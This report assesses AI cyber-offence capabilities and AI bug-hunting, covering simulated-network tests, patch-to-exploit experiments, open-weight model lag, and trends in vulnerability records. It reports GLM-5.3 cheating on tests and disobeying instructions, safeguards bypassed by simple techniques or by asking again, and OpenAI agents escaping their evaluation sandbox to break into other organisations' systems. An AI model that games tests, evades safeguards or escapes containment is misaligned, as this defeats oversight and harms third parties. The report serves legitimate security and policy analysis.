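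AISI also uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI could not say whether this was the start of a faster trend.

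AISI's larger tests are simulated networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", simulates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI measures progress by the number of steps completed, and full success means completing all 32.

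*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second network that simulates industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The Decoder notes that the newest models had outgrown AISI's tests. Passing a test shows that a model has a capability, but not how much further that capability extends.

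GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing during a long task. In the second case, a human attacker could help by restarting the agent with a better plan.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, did better on a different set of tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result that the security firm Irregular had recorded from an openly available model. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds only once scores the same as one that always succeeds, but it is sensible if an attacker can keep trying.

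GLM-5.3 cheated to reach some of its correct answers, and Irregular also caught it violating its instructions in separate evaluations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Real attackers don't have to follow a test's rules, so disobedience would not make an agent less dangerous to a victim. But it makes scores less reliable, since a shortcut to the answer may exist only in the test.

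### From a public patch to a working exploit

The experiments most relevant to slow patching are those in which a model starts with a published fix. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues mentioned earlier, Mythos Preview built exploits for browser engines within hours. When the results came out in June 2026, only Anthropic and its chosen partners could use that model.

By October, the same kind of result no longer required a restricted model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. They were one-click exploits, meaning the victim only has to open a link. The model used security fixes that Firefox's developers had already made public in the browser's source code but had not yet delivered to users as an update.

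A Firefox user who installed every update immediately would still have been exposed between the publication of a fix's code and the release of the update. Only the developers can close that gap, by shipping fixes sooner or publishing the code later. An agency that is slow to install updates lengthens its own exposure.

An attacker could also use a browser exploit as the first step in taking over a caseworker's computer and, through it, a legacy system. The attacker would still have to get from the browser to the rest of the computer, and from there to the legacy system, without anyone noticing.

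Both experiments used software with public code, whose developers publish each fix separately. Vendors of closed products usually release a finished update that combines many changes, which makes the security fix harder to pick out. Neither experiment measured how much this slows a model down.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Estimates of how long open-weight models will take to match the best closed ones, and so how long defenders have to prepare, range from about four months to more than a year.

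| Estimated lag | Source | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 months | CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | GLM-5.3 against the best US models |
| 4 to 7 months | AISI | GLM-5.2: 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on "The Last Ones" |
| 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on an index of several cyber benchmarks |
| About 8 months (5.4 to 10) | Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models since 2024 on twelve benchmarks |
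| About 10 to 14 months | Lbath and colleagues | First documented use on real software |

Part of the difference comes from the period covered. Lbath and colleagues fitted a single delay to all the record-setting models since 2024, so their eight months is an average over the whole period, and it will overstate the current gap if the gap has been closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, before it narrowed.

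The estimated lag also depends on the tasks used. AISI found a longer lag on its simulated networks than on short tasks, though it considers the networks weaker evidence because it has so few of them. CAISI and Epoch AI both evaluated GLM-5.3, but their estimates of its lag differed by two or three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* presents Epoch's figure, which depends on how Epoch's index weights each benchmark. A model that leads on CyberGym but trails by more than 20 points on ExploitBench will look closer to the frontier if CyberGym gets more weight. CAISI and AISI agreed about GLM-5.3's predecessor. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, as AISI did on its short tasks.

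The figures of 10 to 14 months instead measure the time from when any system first did a job on real software without human help to the first documented case of an open-weight model doing the same. Lbath and colleagues treat these delays as upper bounds because a case is documented only after someone tries the model, succeeds and publishes the result, which criminals don't do.

The closest match so far comes from Anthropic's browser-engine tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%. With this number of attempts, a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance, and Lbath and colleagues call the two models indistinguishable on this test. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for safeguards on powerful models, so it has an interest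 in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, though no obvious interest in showing that a rival nearly equalled its own restricted model within four months.

Those four months start in April 2026, when Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. In that time, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A government agency outside the programme benefited only if those flaws were in products it uses and it had installed the fixes by August, and the head start did not make the agency's own code any safer.

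Safeguards did little to lengthen the delay. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, but Fasano and colleagues got past the model's protections between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused AISI's requests only occasionally, and AISI overcame the refusals by asking again.

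Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Low prices help an attacker only where the model has some chance of success, because repeating a run that always stalls at the same step achieves nothing more. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the network than a mid-range Claude model released seven months earlier.

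### What the tests leave out

AISI's networks have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an agent can try hundreds of passwords or scan every machine and lose only the tokens it uses. In a well-monitored agency, the same behaviour would attract attention within minutes. Success in 6 of 10 attempts therefore overstates what the model would achieve there. But many agencies are not well monitored, as the GovAssure reviews found in Britain, so an undefended simulation may closely resemble some real networks.

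The tests also provide little evidence about custom code. CyberGym and the AI Cyber Challenge give the agent the source code, which an attacker would have for the open-source components of a benefits site but usually not for the parts a contractor wrote. AISI includes web attacks among its short tasks but doesn't publish separate results for services whose code the agent has never seen.

Many benchmark targets also crash when the agent succeeds, so a program can score the attempt by checking whether two versions of the software crash. That method doesn't work for the missing permission check in the invented benefits site, which causes no crash. To recognise it as a vulnerability, an agent has to understand who should be allowed to see what. Such mistakes are common in the administrative software that governments commission, so the most precise benchmarks measure a skill that is only partly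 relevant to that software.

The main benchmarks contain no COBOL programs or mainframe software. CyberGym's projects are mainly in C and C++, the AI Cyber Challenge used C and Java, and ExploitBench uses a browser engine. High scores on them make it plausible that a model could learn how a COBOL tax program works if given the code, but they don't measure this. The language may be less unfamiliar to a model than everything around it, such as overnight batch jobs, proprietary databases and access rules that a department set up decades ago.

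In other respects the tests may understate the danger. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tasks and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Testers also set spending limits and leave the agent to work alone, while a determined attacker could spend more and help the agent when it gets stuck. Results are also hard to compare across studies. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that they often assessed agents in incompatible ways. It also points out that a final success rate doesn't show whether an agent used a practical amount of time and money.

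Laboratory and real attacks differ most in the consequences of failure. If every attempt had the same 12% chance of success, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average to get one working exploit. But the chance probably varies between flaws. A model may succeed nearly every time with a few flaws and never with the rest, in which case further attempts at a hard flaw are wasted. In a laboratory, each failure costs a few dollars. On a live system, it may crash the service, fill a log with errors or reveal to the owner which flaw the attacker is trying to exploit.

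Attackers can avoid much of this risk by practising on a copy of the software, where defenders don't see failed attempts and failure has as little consequence as in the laboratory. They can download open-source components and buy many commercial products, but they usually have no copy of a program that exists only in a government data centre.

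## AI bug-hunting on software in real use

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in software in real use, unlike in a laboratory target, so someone has to check each flaw that an AI agent reports. In 2025 maintainers complained that most such reports were wrong. By late 2026 most reports from the best systems were right, although the measured share depends heavily on who checks the reports and what they count as a flaw.

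### How a bug hunt runs

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, divide a bug hunt into five stages, based on their work at Arizona State University. The agent first studies the target to learn where it accepts input, how its parts fit together and which open-source components it contains. It then narrows the search to certain parts of the program and certain kinds of flaw. Next it reads that code and proposes specific flaws. It tests each proposal, and drops or revises the ones that fail. Finally, it or the researchers report the rest to whoever can fix them. Agents did much better with these stages than when the researchers only told them to look for flaws.

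Suppose an agent reads the code of the invented benefits site and notices that the function that returns a letter never checks who owns it. This may not be a bug, because another part of the program may already have made the check. To find out, the agent can set up its own copy of the site, create two claimants, log in as one and request the other's letter. If the site returns the letter, the agent has confirmed the bug with a test that the maintainers can repeat.

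An unconfirmed guess about a flaw is worth little, because language models produce plausible guesses faster than anyone can check them. If 5% of an agent's reports are right, maintainers have to read an average of about 20 to find one real flaw, compared with about 1.1 if 90% are right. Attackers need confirmation too, because an exploit for a flaw that doesn't exist achieves nothing and may alert the target.

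A reported vulnerability can be a false alarm even when its demonstration works. The Arizona State agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and tested a demonstration of each on a local copy, but the researchers still found many false alarms. Some attacks worked only in the test set-up. In one case, the agent reported that a user could reach another user's data, but the organisation's rules allowed both users to see it. An agent testing the benefits site could make the same mistake about a couple with a joint claim.

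### How much the AI did, and how often it was right

Published accounts of AI bug hunts are hard to compare because one company may count suspicious lines of code and another only flaws that a maintainer has accepted. The amount of human help also varies. In a November 2026 review, Lbath and colleagues, of NIST, the University of Maryland and Université Grenoble Alpes, grade these accounts on common scales, with separate ratings for finding a flaw, confirming it, patching it and checking the patch.

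The autonomy scale, modelled on the one for self-driving cars, starts at A0, where the AI contributes nothing. At A1 it advises a person who does the work, and at A2 it carries out steps a person specifies. At A3 it plans and runs the whole task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck. At A4 it completes the task on a given target without help. At A5 it also chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods.

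The correctness scale measures the share of delivered results that are correct. If most are wrong, the work is rated "below the bar" and doesn't count towards any autonomy level. "Capable" means that most are right, and "expert" means that they are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published a rate for experts. The top grade is for expert accuracy on code that specialists and fuzzers (programs that bombard software with random input) had already examined for years. The scale ignores flaws that the AI missed, since nobody knows how many there were, so an agent that reported one genuine flaw and missed fifty would get a perfect score.

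The evidence also falls into three grades. The lowest covers claims by the organisation that built the system, the middle covers reports with details outsiders can check, and the highest requires independent confirmation.

| Date | First documented result on real software | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Agents run whole searches and find zero-days that receive CVE numbers | A3, capable |
| May 2025 | Maintainers confirm or fix 94% of the bugs that an agent called RepoAudit reports | A3, expert |
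| June 2025 | An agent from the security firm XBOW finds and confirms flaws without help | A4, capable |
| August 2025 | A research system for Android apps confirms 97% of the zero-days it reports | A4, expert |
| October 2025 | Google's CodeMender and other agents write patches that open-source projects accept | A4, capable |
| April 2026 | Chrome's developers confirm flaws found by an agent using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 | A4, capable |
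| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws in code that experts had examined for years | A4, expert in audited code |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents under evaluation choose outside systems and break into them | A5, capable |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's patching service for partners has to undo only 0.53% of its fixes | A4, expert |
| October 2026 | 94.5% of the reports from a system using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro prove true | A4, expert |

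AI agents could find, confirm and patch flaws without help before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. The evidence is stronger for finding and confirming flaws than for patching them. Independent parties have verified the best results on the first two tasks, but most reports on whether agents can check their own patches come from the agents' developers.

The grades also involve judgement. AI agents did most of the reading for the review, drawing on a collection of about 53,000 sources, and two authors then checked every dated result. In a first trial, the authors agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in only 10 of 16 cases. After the authors made their rules more precise, they agreed with the agents in 15 of 16.

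Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of the strongest models had to direct the work and validate the results. This is compatible with an A4 grade, which reflects the most independent work anyone has documented and doesn't count checking the results afterwards as help. Most users probably get less out of the same model than the people who achieved the best documented result.

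### The main campaigns

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep was among the first AI agents to report zero-days in real software. According to Lbath and colleagues, Google had reported 87 of the agent's findings by the end of October 2026, and maintainers had fixed 82 of them. A fix is better evidence that a bug is real than a reviewer's opinion, because maintainers rarely spend time repairing something that works. But these were selected reports, so the total doesn't show how many wrong guesses the agent made.

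XBOW sent its agent's findings to HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws, and reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking in the first half of 2025. By June the organisations had closed 886 of its reports and judged 72% of them genuine. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, which probably raised that share. Lbath and colleagues note that without this result, the first unaided search would date from August 2025 instead of June. A high ranking also depends partly on the number of reports, which favours an agent that can test many targets at once.

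Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser using Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla had no reason to accept false alarms, because it had to do the repairs. The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence, because Mozilla may also have searched longer or prepared the agents better the second time.

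The Firefox work was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for the roughly 50 partners with access to the model. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity, and considered the false-alarm rate lower than human testers'.

Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic had six outside security firms assess most of a group of 1,752 of these high or critical flaws, and assessed a few itself. They confirmed 90.6% as genuine, but only 62.4% as both genuine and of high or critical severity. Nearly a third of the genuine flaws were less serious than the model had rated them. One of the serious flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library, where the model built an exploit that could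 forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

The totals have since grown, and by 2 November Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates on its public dashboard. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before triage. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. More than 31,000 remained unreviewed by outside firms, and a smaller share of these may be confirmed because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings.

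The flaws counted as "confirmed" also include some that someone else had already reported, and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix because the software was never meant to withstand that kind of attack. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable measure. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. It contained 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt the claimed accuracy. These counts are weak evidence against it, because the number of fixes depends on how fast volunteers work, and withdrawals made up only 9% of the ledger. Garrity's severity figures are more damaging. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the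 top two severity categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, has a commercial interest because it sells information on which vulnerabilities deserve attention, but anyone can check the ledger.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them while the flaws are unpatched, but outsiders can verify only a small part of its results until it publishes more.

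### What curl's developers saw

The fullest account from developers who receive AI-assisted bug reports comes from curl, a program and code library that much other software includes to transfer data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), complained in *Death by a thousand slops* that false AI-written reports were exhausting the team. In a 2025 statement quoted by OSnews, he said the project had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help and would ban anyone who sent "AI slop". According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 proved genuine. The project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

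AI gave better results in 2025 when people who knew the tools ran them and worked with the developers. In October, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week* that the team had reviewed 809 possible issues from two AI tools and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. He thought they had made most of the easy fixes and that returns were diminishing.

The drop in reports did not last. In April 2026, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that false ones were no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% were genuine vulnerabilities, a rate as high as before AI or slightly higher, and almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Linux, Python and Django, told him they had noticed the same change. He calls his poll unscientific, but it suggests that better tools were the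 main cause. The end of the bounty may also have discouraged people who were guessing in the hope of payment.

Much of the gap between the 15% rate and Anthropic's 90% comes from what each side counts, as a later scan of curl illustrates. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the developers checked 45 findings from an AI scan and accepted five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. In the remaining case the existing code was correct, and the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. The scan's accuracy is therefore 11% for a reader who wants to know about dangers to users, and 91% (41 of 45) for one who wants to know about any fault in the code. Anthropic's standard falls between these two, because its reviewers look for vulnerabilities but accept some that a maintainer would dismiss.

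The number of good reports has become a burden. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying in May 2026 that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Willison also quotes him as saying that every curl vulnerability of the last few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the latest high-severity one dated from October 2023. Many valid reports about a small, carefully maintained program like curl don't imply that it was dangerous, but an old program that nobody has examined for years might fare much worse.

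Maintainers have also begun to give up on keeping flaws secret. Since 26 October 2026, according to Stenberg, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Linux developers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public, according to Lbath and colleagues. The likely reason is that someone else with the same tools will soon find it. In October three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language many websites are written in, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Agencies that use such software can no longer count on a fix being ready before attackers learn of the flaw.

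### Whether newer models find more flaws

Epoch AI's June 2026 review found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, but did not reach the same conclusion about its ability to find flaws. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities of 21 major organisations, which exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use of its models, so its partners were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE says even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program.

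Mythos Preview found little new in curl, which other AI scanners had already examined. Garrity reports one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms, and Stenberg saw no sign that the model had outdone the earlier tools. That same spring, other people sent curl so many genuine reports that Stenberg expected to announce at least six vulnerabilities with a single release. The number of people searching and the time they spend may matter as much as the model they use.

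Epoch thinks the practical gain in bug-hunting may be mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save people time. Garrity's figures suggest that Claude's severity ratings still need a lot of checking. If Epoch is right, keeping the best model from the public protected old software less than it seemed to, because attackers could already search for flaws with models anyone could buy.

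### From open-source projects to government systems

Nearly all of these campaigns searched open-source projects or widely used products. Governments run much of the same software, and the results apply directly to that part of their systems. The flaws Anthropic has made public include some in the Linux kernel, the web server nginx, the database PostgreSQL and the encryption library OpenSSL, and one in DHIS2, which many health ministries use to manage national health data. Most of the published flaws are memory errors, but several are failures to check who is allowed to do what, like the one in the invented benefits site.

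Old copies of shared components are especially exposed. Bajaj and colleagues also examined firmware, the software built into devices. They asked an agent to identify the open-source projects in the firmware and check whether it still contained flaws that those projects had fixed long ago. Manufacturers often copy a component once and then fall behind on its security updates. An attacker could use the same method on an agency's old network equipment, or on any legacy product they can get a copy of, without having to discover a new flaw.

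Vendors of closed products usually deliver compiled code, machine instructions that people can hardly read. A decompiler turns these back into something like the original program, but without most of its names and much of its structure. The Arizona State agents used decompiled code to find several flaws in Windows drivers (programs that connect the operating system to hardware) and a reproducible one in a closed Apple driver. In one session the decompiler wasn't running, but the agent still found problems by reading a plain listing of the machine instructions.

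The agents were much less reliable with compiled Windows drivers. Most of the flaws they proposed did not exist, and people still had to sort through them. The results improved when the researchers first restored meaningful names and data types. Bajaj and colleagues used ordinary commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6, so stronger models may do better. The researchers give no success rates and did not try mainframe programs. Their work shows that closed code is a weaker barrier than it was, but not how much weaker.

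Attackers targeting an agency's custom programs usually have access only to the live service. Outsiders testing companies through HackerOne are often in the same position, so XBOW's results are probably the best large-scale evidence on this kind of target. However, those companies had invited the tests, and organisations that do so tend to take security seriously. OpenAI also tests its models on 34 web applications with known flaws, without giving the models the source code or a description of the flaw. CERT-EU reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on this benchmark, although its training data may have included descriptions of some of the flaws.

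The clearest real case was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from the environment in which the company was evaluating them. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face and the independent evaluator METR confirmed the incident. It shows that AI agents can break into live systems that nobody had set up as tests, but a single incident can't show how often they would succeed against a typical government service.

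Agencies have one advantage over attackers here, because they can let an agent read their own code. CERT-EU gave its agents the source code and access to the running application. It says they consistently found exploitable flaws in production-grade software, but it publishes no success rate. None of these campaigns has published separate results for programs that a government commissioned for its own use, such as a COBOL payments system.

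Even an agent that can read the code may not know the agency's rules on who may see what. An attacker doesn't need these rules, because someone who receives a stranger's medical letter can tell that the attack has worked. The agency does need them, to distinguish real flaws from intended behaviour. In an old benefits system, the rules may exist only in the code and in the memories of a few long-serving staff.

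## What public vulnerability records show

Public vulnerability records cover every flaw that a vendor, project or researcher discloses, including those in software that no bug-hunting campaign chose to search. They can therefore show whether AI has changed the number of known flaws, how quickly developers fix them and how quickly attackers exploit them. In 2026 the number of known flaws more than doubled, while the best-documented measures of speed barely changed.

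The fullest analysis is in a November 2026 review by Lbath and colleagues, who also rated AI bug-hunting agents. They counted flaws using the 304,028 records dated 2018 or later in the CVE list at the end of October 2026. They measured time to fix using Chrome's public bug tracker and a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors. They measured time to exploit using CISA's known-exploited list and three public collections of exploit code.

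### More flaws, and more serious ones

The CVE Program's members published 89,749 records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. In January 2026 they published 4,302, and by October the monthly figure had reached 16,949, almost four times as many. Records increased for every type of flaw, but six organisations accounted for two-thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft.

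More records can mean that people found more flaws, or that organisations recorded more of the flaws they already knew about. VulnCheck, for instance, says it expanded its publishing of records in early 2026. Disclosures in a private database also rose much less than CVE records did. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 21,667 disclosures in the first half of 2026, only 8% more than in its comparison period. The gap is partly due to timing, because CVE records grew fastest after June.

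Few records describe how the flaw was found. Only 43% of the 2026 records credit a finder, and 2,290 name an AI system, up from 268 in 2025. Those 2,290 are about 2.5% of the 2026 total and 4% of the increase from 2025. The true share is certainly higher, since finders don't have to mention their tools, but nobody knows by how much.

Two other changes fit the view that AI is behind much of the growth. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as in 2025, whereas that number had not grown more than 1.3 times in any earlier year back to 2019. Third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, published only 1.6 times as many. Vendors always had access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues infer that a new way of searching it has helped them most. The number of credited finders also rose, from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups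 with no earlier credit. That share had been falling for years, to 51% in 2025. Some people new to crime can presumably now find flaws too.

Issuers are also rating flaws as more severe. They rated 46% of the 2025 records critical or high (a severity score of at least 7 out of 10), and 56% of those from July to October 2026. The rise is not due to a change in the mix of issuers or flaws. But it began before AI could have caused it. Among the same group of issuers, the share was 38% in 2023 and 42% in 2024. Records that credit an AI system are about as severe as the other records from the same issuers.

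### Flaws at least ten years old

For legacy systems, the most relevant figure in these records is how long a flaw had existed before it was disclosed. An old system is often safe from a flaw that programmers introduced last year, because it runs a version without the faulty code, but a flaw from 2012 may be in both the current version and the one on an agency's forgotten server.

Lbath and colleagues dated flaws by the software release that introduced them. From July to October 2026, monthly reports of critical and high-severity flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025 across four groups of software: the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other products with dated releases.

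Most of this increase follows the general surge. Old flaws' share of the dated records rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points, so searchers are finding far more flaws of every age. The dated records are also a narrow sample, because researchers can date most Linux kernel flaws but only 2% to 3% of the rest. The products whose flaws they can date include nothing like a department's COBOL payments program.

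### How fast developers fix flaws

In the Zero Day Initiative sample, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, although more reports might have been expected to slow repairs.

This measure would be slow to show a change, because the programme gives vendors 120 days and people tend to finish shortly before a deadline, whether they have ten reports to deal with or thirty. The median also leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed, and none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, which may be an early sign of strain, but that quarter's data cover only six weeks and 28 fixes.

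Chrome's tracker includes reports that credit AI. Chrome's developers fixed the bugs in those reports in a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general in 2026. Chrome has a large, well-funded security team, so these times are close to the best case.

Many reports never lead to a fix. The share that does varies greatly with the way the reports reach the developers.

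| Programme | How developers receive reports | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (2021, before language models) | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Google Project Zero (2019–21, before language models) | Selected by experts | 376 | 93% |
| Google Big Sleep | Selected | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot (2019–23, before language models) | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
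| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Outside maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of the reports that programmes sent them in bulk, and 58% to 94% of selected reports. Some bulk reports are recent, so the share fixed will grow, and selected reports tend to be more serious and better documented. But syzbot, an automated bug-finder for Linux, had the same problem with unfixed reports before language models. Volume alone is not the obstacle, because projects fixed most of the 23,907 reports from OSS-Fuzz, which arrived as part of their normal work.

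None of these figures covers deployment, the stage where governments lose the most time. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the known-exploited vulnerabilities on their systems.

### Two averages for time to exploit

According to Lbath and colleagues, the median time from a flaw's CVE record to its entry in the known-exploited list was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, between 24% and 30% of the listed flaws were on the list by the day of their CVE record, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 or 2 days previously.

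*M-Trends 2026*, the annual review by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026). Kutscher takes this to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

Mandiant measures the time from a flaw's patch to the first known attack that uses it, while Lbath and colleagues measure the time from the flaw's CVE record to its listing by CISA. If spies used a flaw for a year before anyone noticed, and the patch, the record and the listing then all appeared on the same day, Mandiant would count minus 365 days and Lbath and colleagues would count zero.

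The choice between a mean and a median matters as much. In the invented example below, each flaw's patch and CVE record come out on the same day.

| Flaw | Days from patch to first attack | Days from record to CISA's list |
|---|---|---|
| A | −60 | 0 |
| B | −5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 9 |
| E | 20 | 24 |
| **Mean** | **−7** | **7.6** |
| **Median** | **3** | **4** |

The same five flaws yield a mean of minus seven days on Mandiant's clock and a median of four days on the other clock. Without Flaw A, the mean would be about plus six days. Real cases can be far more extreme. Bilge and Dumitraş found in 2012 that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Adding one such flaw to 31 flaws that attackers first used ten days after the patch would bring the mean down to about zero.

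The samples differ too. Mandiant's analysis for 2023 covered 138 flaws disclosed that year that attackers were known to have used. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, attackers first used 97 of them before the patch and 41 after it. This count supports Kutscher's reading better than the mean does, at least for the flaws that Mandiant tracks. It doesn't support the claim in *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) that attackers often strike a week before the patch, and a mean of minus seven days doesn't show how many attacks came at that point.

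The figure is also not precise to within a few days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. The measure counts from the release of a patch, so it cannot cover products that no longer get patches. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum (matthewnichols, 2024), confirms that the zero-day count excludes end-of-life technology, which many agencies run.

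AI is unlikely to be the main reason Mandiant's mean time to exploit has fallen so far. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023, before AI agents were finding zero-days in real software. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives minus one day for 2024. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The number of zero-days hasn't surged either. Google counted 90 disclosed in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year over the past five years.

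The difference between the two averages matters in practice for a government, because faster patching can't stop an attack that comes before the patch but still limits the damage. Mandiant found at least two groups exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a document-sharing product, before the July 2025 patches, and three more that began afterwards.

### VulnCheck's longer list

VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, which is larger than CISA's. Of 61 flaws that attackers tried to exploit on VulnCheck's decoy machines in the first half of 2026, CISA had listed only 12. VulnCheck also includes flaws however old they were when it first saw evidence of an attack, whereas Lbath and colleagues leave out those that CISA took more than 90 days to list, so VulnCheck's median times are much longer. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that its median fell from 120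 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

| First evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of the CVE record | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year later | 36.2% | 29.9% |

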